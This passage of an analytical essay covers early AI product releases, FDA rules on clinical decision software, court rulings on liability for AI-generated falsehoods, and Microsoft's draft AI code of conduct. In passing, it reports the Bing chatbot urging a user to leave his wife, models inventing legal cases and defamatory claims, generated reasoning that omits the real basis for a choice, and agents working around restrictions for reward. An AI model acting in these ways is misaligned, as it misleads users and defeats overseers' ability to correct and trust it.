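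Microsoft was less careful about long conversations. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to the chatbot for two hours, and it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. The company said that only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 messages or more, so a much looser limit at launch would have inconvenienced few users.

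### The case for releasing early

Makers can fairly say that people wanted direct answers. Even Emily Bender, one of the strongest critics of using language models for search, told MIT Technology Review that she kept a Google Assistant in her kitchen to convert units in recipes and that getting information by voice was sometimes "super convenient". By one widely reported estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

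Access also had measurable benefits. In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations. Those who could use ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated the quality of their work 18% higher. A company that waited another two years for better sources or calibration would have delayed these gains for all its users.

ChatGPT's popularity is weaker evidence about the particular properties it lacked. Its users could choose between a chatbot without sources and a search engine without a chatbot, while Bing's users got a chatbot with sources. The choice ChatGPT's users made therefore doesn't show that they would have rejected a chatbot with sources.

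The last argument is that release exposes faults that testers miss. Microsoft wrote after Bing's first week that the only way to improve such a product was to have people use it, and it did fix the problem with long conversations within days. But in November 2022, a user of an earlier test version in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was rude and unhelpful when challenged, so a small release had already given warning of the trouble. The argument is a good reason to let some people try a product early, but a weaker reason to open it to millions before acting on what the first users report.

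Once one company has released a product, its rivals find it harder to hold back theirs, as Branwen argued about agents. A rule that applies to all of them can reduce that pressure, and medicine has had such a rule for ten years.

### Software whose advice a professional can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that recommends a treatment can count as one. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some of this software from the definition, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, a product has to meet four criteria:

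1. It does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and not rely primarily on them.

Software that meets all four criteria is "non-device" software, which the FDA doesn't regulate as a device. Software that fails any of them may be a device, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The fourth criterion therefore makes opaque software more expensive to bring to market, without banning it, because the maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective.

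The FDA published draft interpretations in 2017 and 2019, and a final one in 2022 that interpreted the third criterion narrowly. Software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally failed it, as did software for urgent decisions. The agency was worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, especially when they have no time to consider anything else.

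The FDA issued a new version of its clinical decision support guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it on January 29. The guidance is now more relaxed about single recommendations. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency won't enforce device rules merely because software gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. The concern about urgency now falls under the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency still treats urgent decisions the same way in practice and hasn't defined "time-critical".

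### MYCIN and a language model under the same test

MYCIN would meet the first three criteria fairly easily. A physician typed in the laboratory results, so the program processed no images or signals, and it recommended drugs to a professional. For the fourth, the physician could type WHY or HOW and read the rules. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA also recommends that makers state the intended use, the patients covered and the inputs required, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, all of which MYCIN's team could have done.

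A readable explanation might still have failed to protect a patient in an emergency. Bacterial meningitis can kill within hours, and a physician with a dying patient may not have time to read and follow a chain of rules about steroids.

Suppose a hospital buys a language model that reads patients' records and recommends an antibiotic. According to Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), the FDA would judge it as it judges rule-based programs, by whether a clinician can independently assess the basis of the advice.

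One version of this tool might print only the name of a drug and a paragraph of generated reasoning. That reasoning might leave out whatever determined the choice, as the experiments with hints showed, so it would be a poor basis for review. A second version might copy the relevant passage from a treatment guideline and show it beside the patient's kidney function and allergies. A physician could then decide whether the drug was suitable without knowing how the model chose it. The second version has a much stronger case under the fourth criterion, although both could run on the same model.

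The criterion preserves a weaker property than MYCIN had. It calls for enough evidence to judge the advice but does not require a faithful record of how the program reached it. This compromise is sensible because any maker of a modern language model can show a guideline, while none can provide such a record.

It is hard to know how many makers have changed a design because of the rule, since a product that qualifies for the exemption doesn't need FDA clearance. The rule also depends on what a maker intends, and it cannot ensure that a busy physician reads the evidence.

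Patients get less from it because the exemption covers only software for professionals. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance doesn't address decision support for consumers. Software that a company sells to patients for diagnosis can still be a device. But American law defines a device mainly by its intended use, so a company can offer a general chatbot, warn that it isn't for diagnosis, and argue that the device rules don't apply. People will describe their symptoms to it anyway, and they are less able than a physician to notice a bad answer.

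### Who is liable for a generated sentence

Search companies had a legal reason to link to other people's pages instead of writing about them. If a page contained a false accusation, the person accused could sue whoever wrote it, while the search company had considerable protection. In May 2026 a German court ruled that Google loses this protection when it writes the answer itself.

Google's AI Overviews wrongly accused two Munich publishers of running subscription scams and operating under changing names (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). On May 28, the Munich Regional Court I prohibited Google from repeating these claims (case 26 O 869/26). Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, 2026).

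The court gave three reasons in its written ruling. AI Overviews are worded differently from their sources, they contained claims that were in none of those sources, and treating them like search results would leave the victims with no remedy. Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* explains that if no website made the accusation, the publishers had no one to sue but Google.

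Google replied that users could check the linked pages. The court rejected this because each overview was presented as a complete answer, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land. The court also observed that Google was undermining its own feature by arguing that people shouldn't take it at face value. Google told The Decoder, in a statement for *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that it designed the overviews to "reflect" information already on the web.

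The ruling gives a company a reason to go back to copying sentences from websites. If Google displayed a sentence from a named website instead of composing one, the court's first two points wouldn't apply, and the victim could sue the website. The effect may be small, however, because this was an interim injunction from a regional court, and the fines apply only if Google repeats the prohibited claims. The ruling was not final, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

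American law makes a similar distinction but has done less to enforce it. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, a website or search engine isn't treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A company that helps create the information doesn't get this protection. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text written by AI goes beyond selecting other people's content and so isn't protected, but his remark wasn't a ruling.

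Losing Section 230's protection doesn't make a company liable, because the victim still has to prove defamation. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could be wrong and because the journalist had soon established that the story was false.

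The two courts therefore treated a reader's ability to check very differently. The cases also differed in what the law required. Walters wanted damages, so under American law he had to show that OpenAI was at fault, while a German court can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood without finding fault. The Georgia journalist also had good reason for doubt, whereas anyone searching for the Munich publishers could have believed the overview. A closer American parallel is the lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, over an AI Overview's false statement that the state's attorney general was suing it.

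If American courts give warnings this much weight, companies can cheaply reduce their liability by adding a line saying that the assistant makes mistakes, instead of providing sources. Such a line does little to help a reader find the mistakes.

### Older properties in professional products

Lawyers have a strong reason to want sources, because they are responsible for what they file. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

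The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis still let subscribers search for the original judgments and check whether later courts have overruled them. Alongside this search, both now offer assistants that retrieve documents from the databases before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by a Stanford team led by Varun Magesh, tested such tools and found that they gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. They did better than GPT-4 without the databases, but still made errors far too often for a lawyer to skip reading the judgments.

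UpToDate, a reference work that hospitals buy for their staff, is a similar example in medicine. Named physicians write and revise its articles, and it grades many of its recommendations by the strength of the evidence. In 2025 its publisher added an AI assistant that answers only from those articles. This restores some of MYCIN's restricted scope, because editors can change the assistant's source material by correcting an article. The assistant can still misstate the articles, however.

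Software developers can also get several of the older properties that ordinary users of the same models can't, including dated model versions, fixed lists of answers and exact citations. It is reasonable to leave some of these out of a consumer product, since a fixed list of answers is useless in a chat box. The reason for letting only developers keep using last month's version is less clear.

### Microsoft's draft code

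On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that would bring back several of these properties through training. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that models would have to make their reasoning visible, stay within the goals that operators set, and accept correction or complete shutdown by authorised people. Text from web pages could not change the core rules, and any AI systems to which a model delegated work would have to accept limits at least as strict. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules.

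That last provision addresses agents' incentive to persist when they should stop. Suppose that getting around a restriction works one time in five, as in the earlier example, and that Microsoft deducted a point for every attempt it detected. Stopping would become the better strategy only if Microsoft detected more than one attempt in five. A written rule therefore needs good monitoring during training, or the reward will train the model to break it.

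Training also can't guarantee that a model's visible reasoning is complete, or that the model will ignore every instruction in a web page.

The code also has a commercial cost. A customer comparing two agents will notice that one finished the job and the other gave up, but may never learn that the first ignored a restriction. Most of the code's benefit would go unnoticed, while Microsoft's agents would look less capable than its rivals' unless customers or regulators demanded the same of those rivals.

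When Microsoft published the draft code, it was not yet using it in training. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the company planned to consult the public, publish a revised version towards the end of the year, and use it to guide its models from 2027. The code covers only models Microsoft develops itself, and the chatbot it hurried out in February 2023 ran on an OpenAI model.
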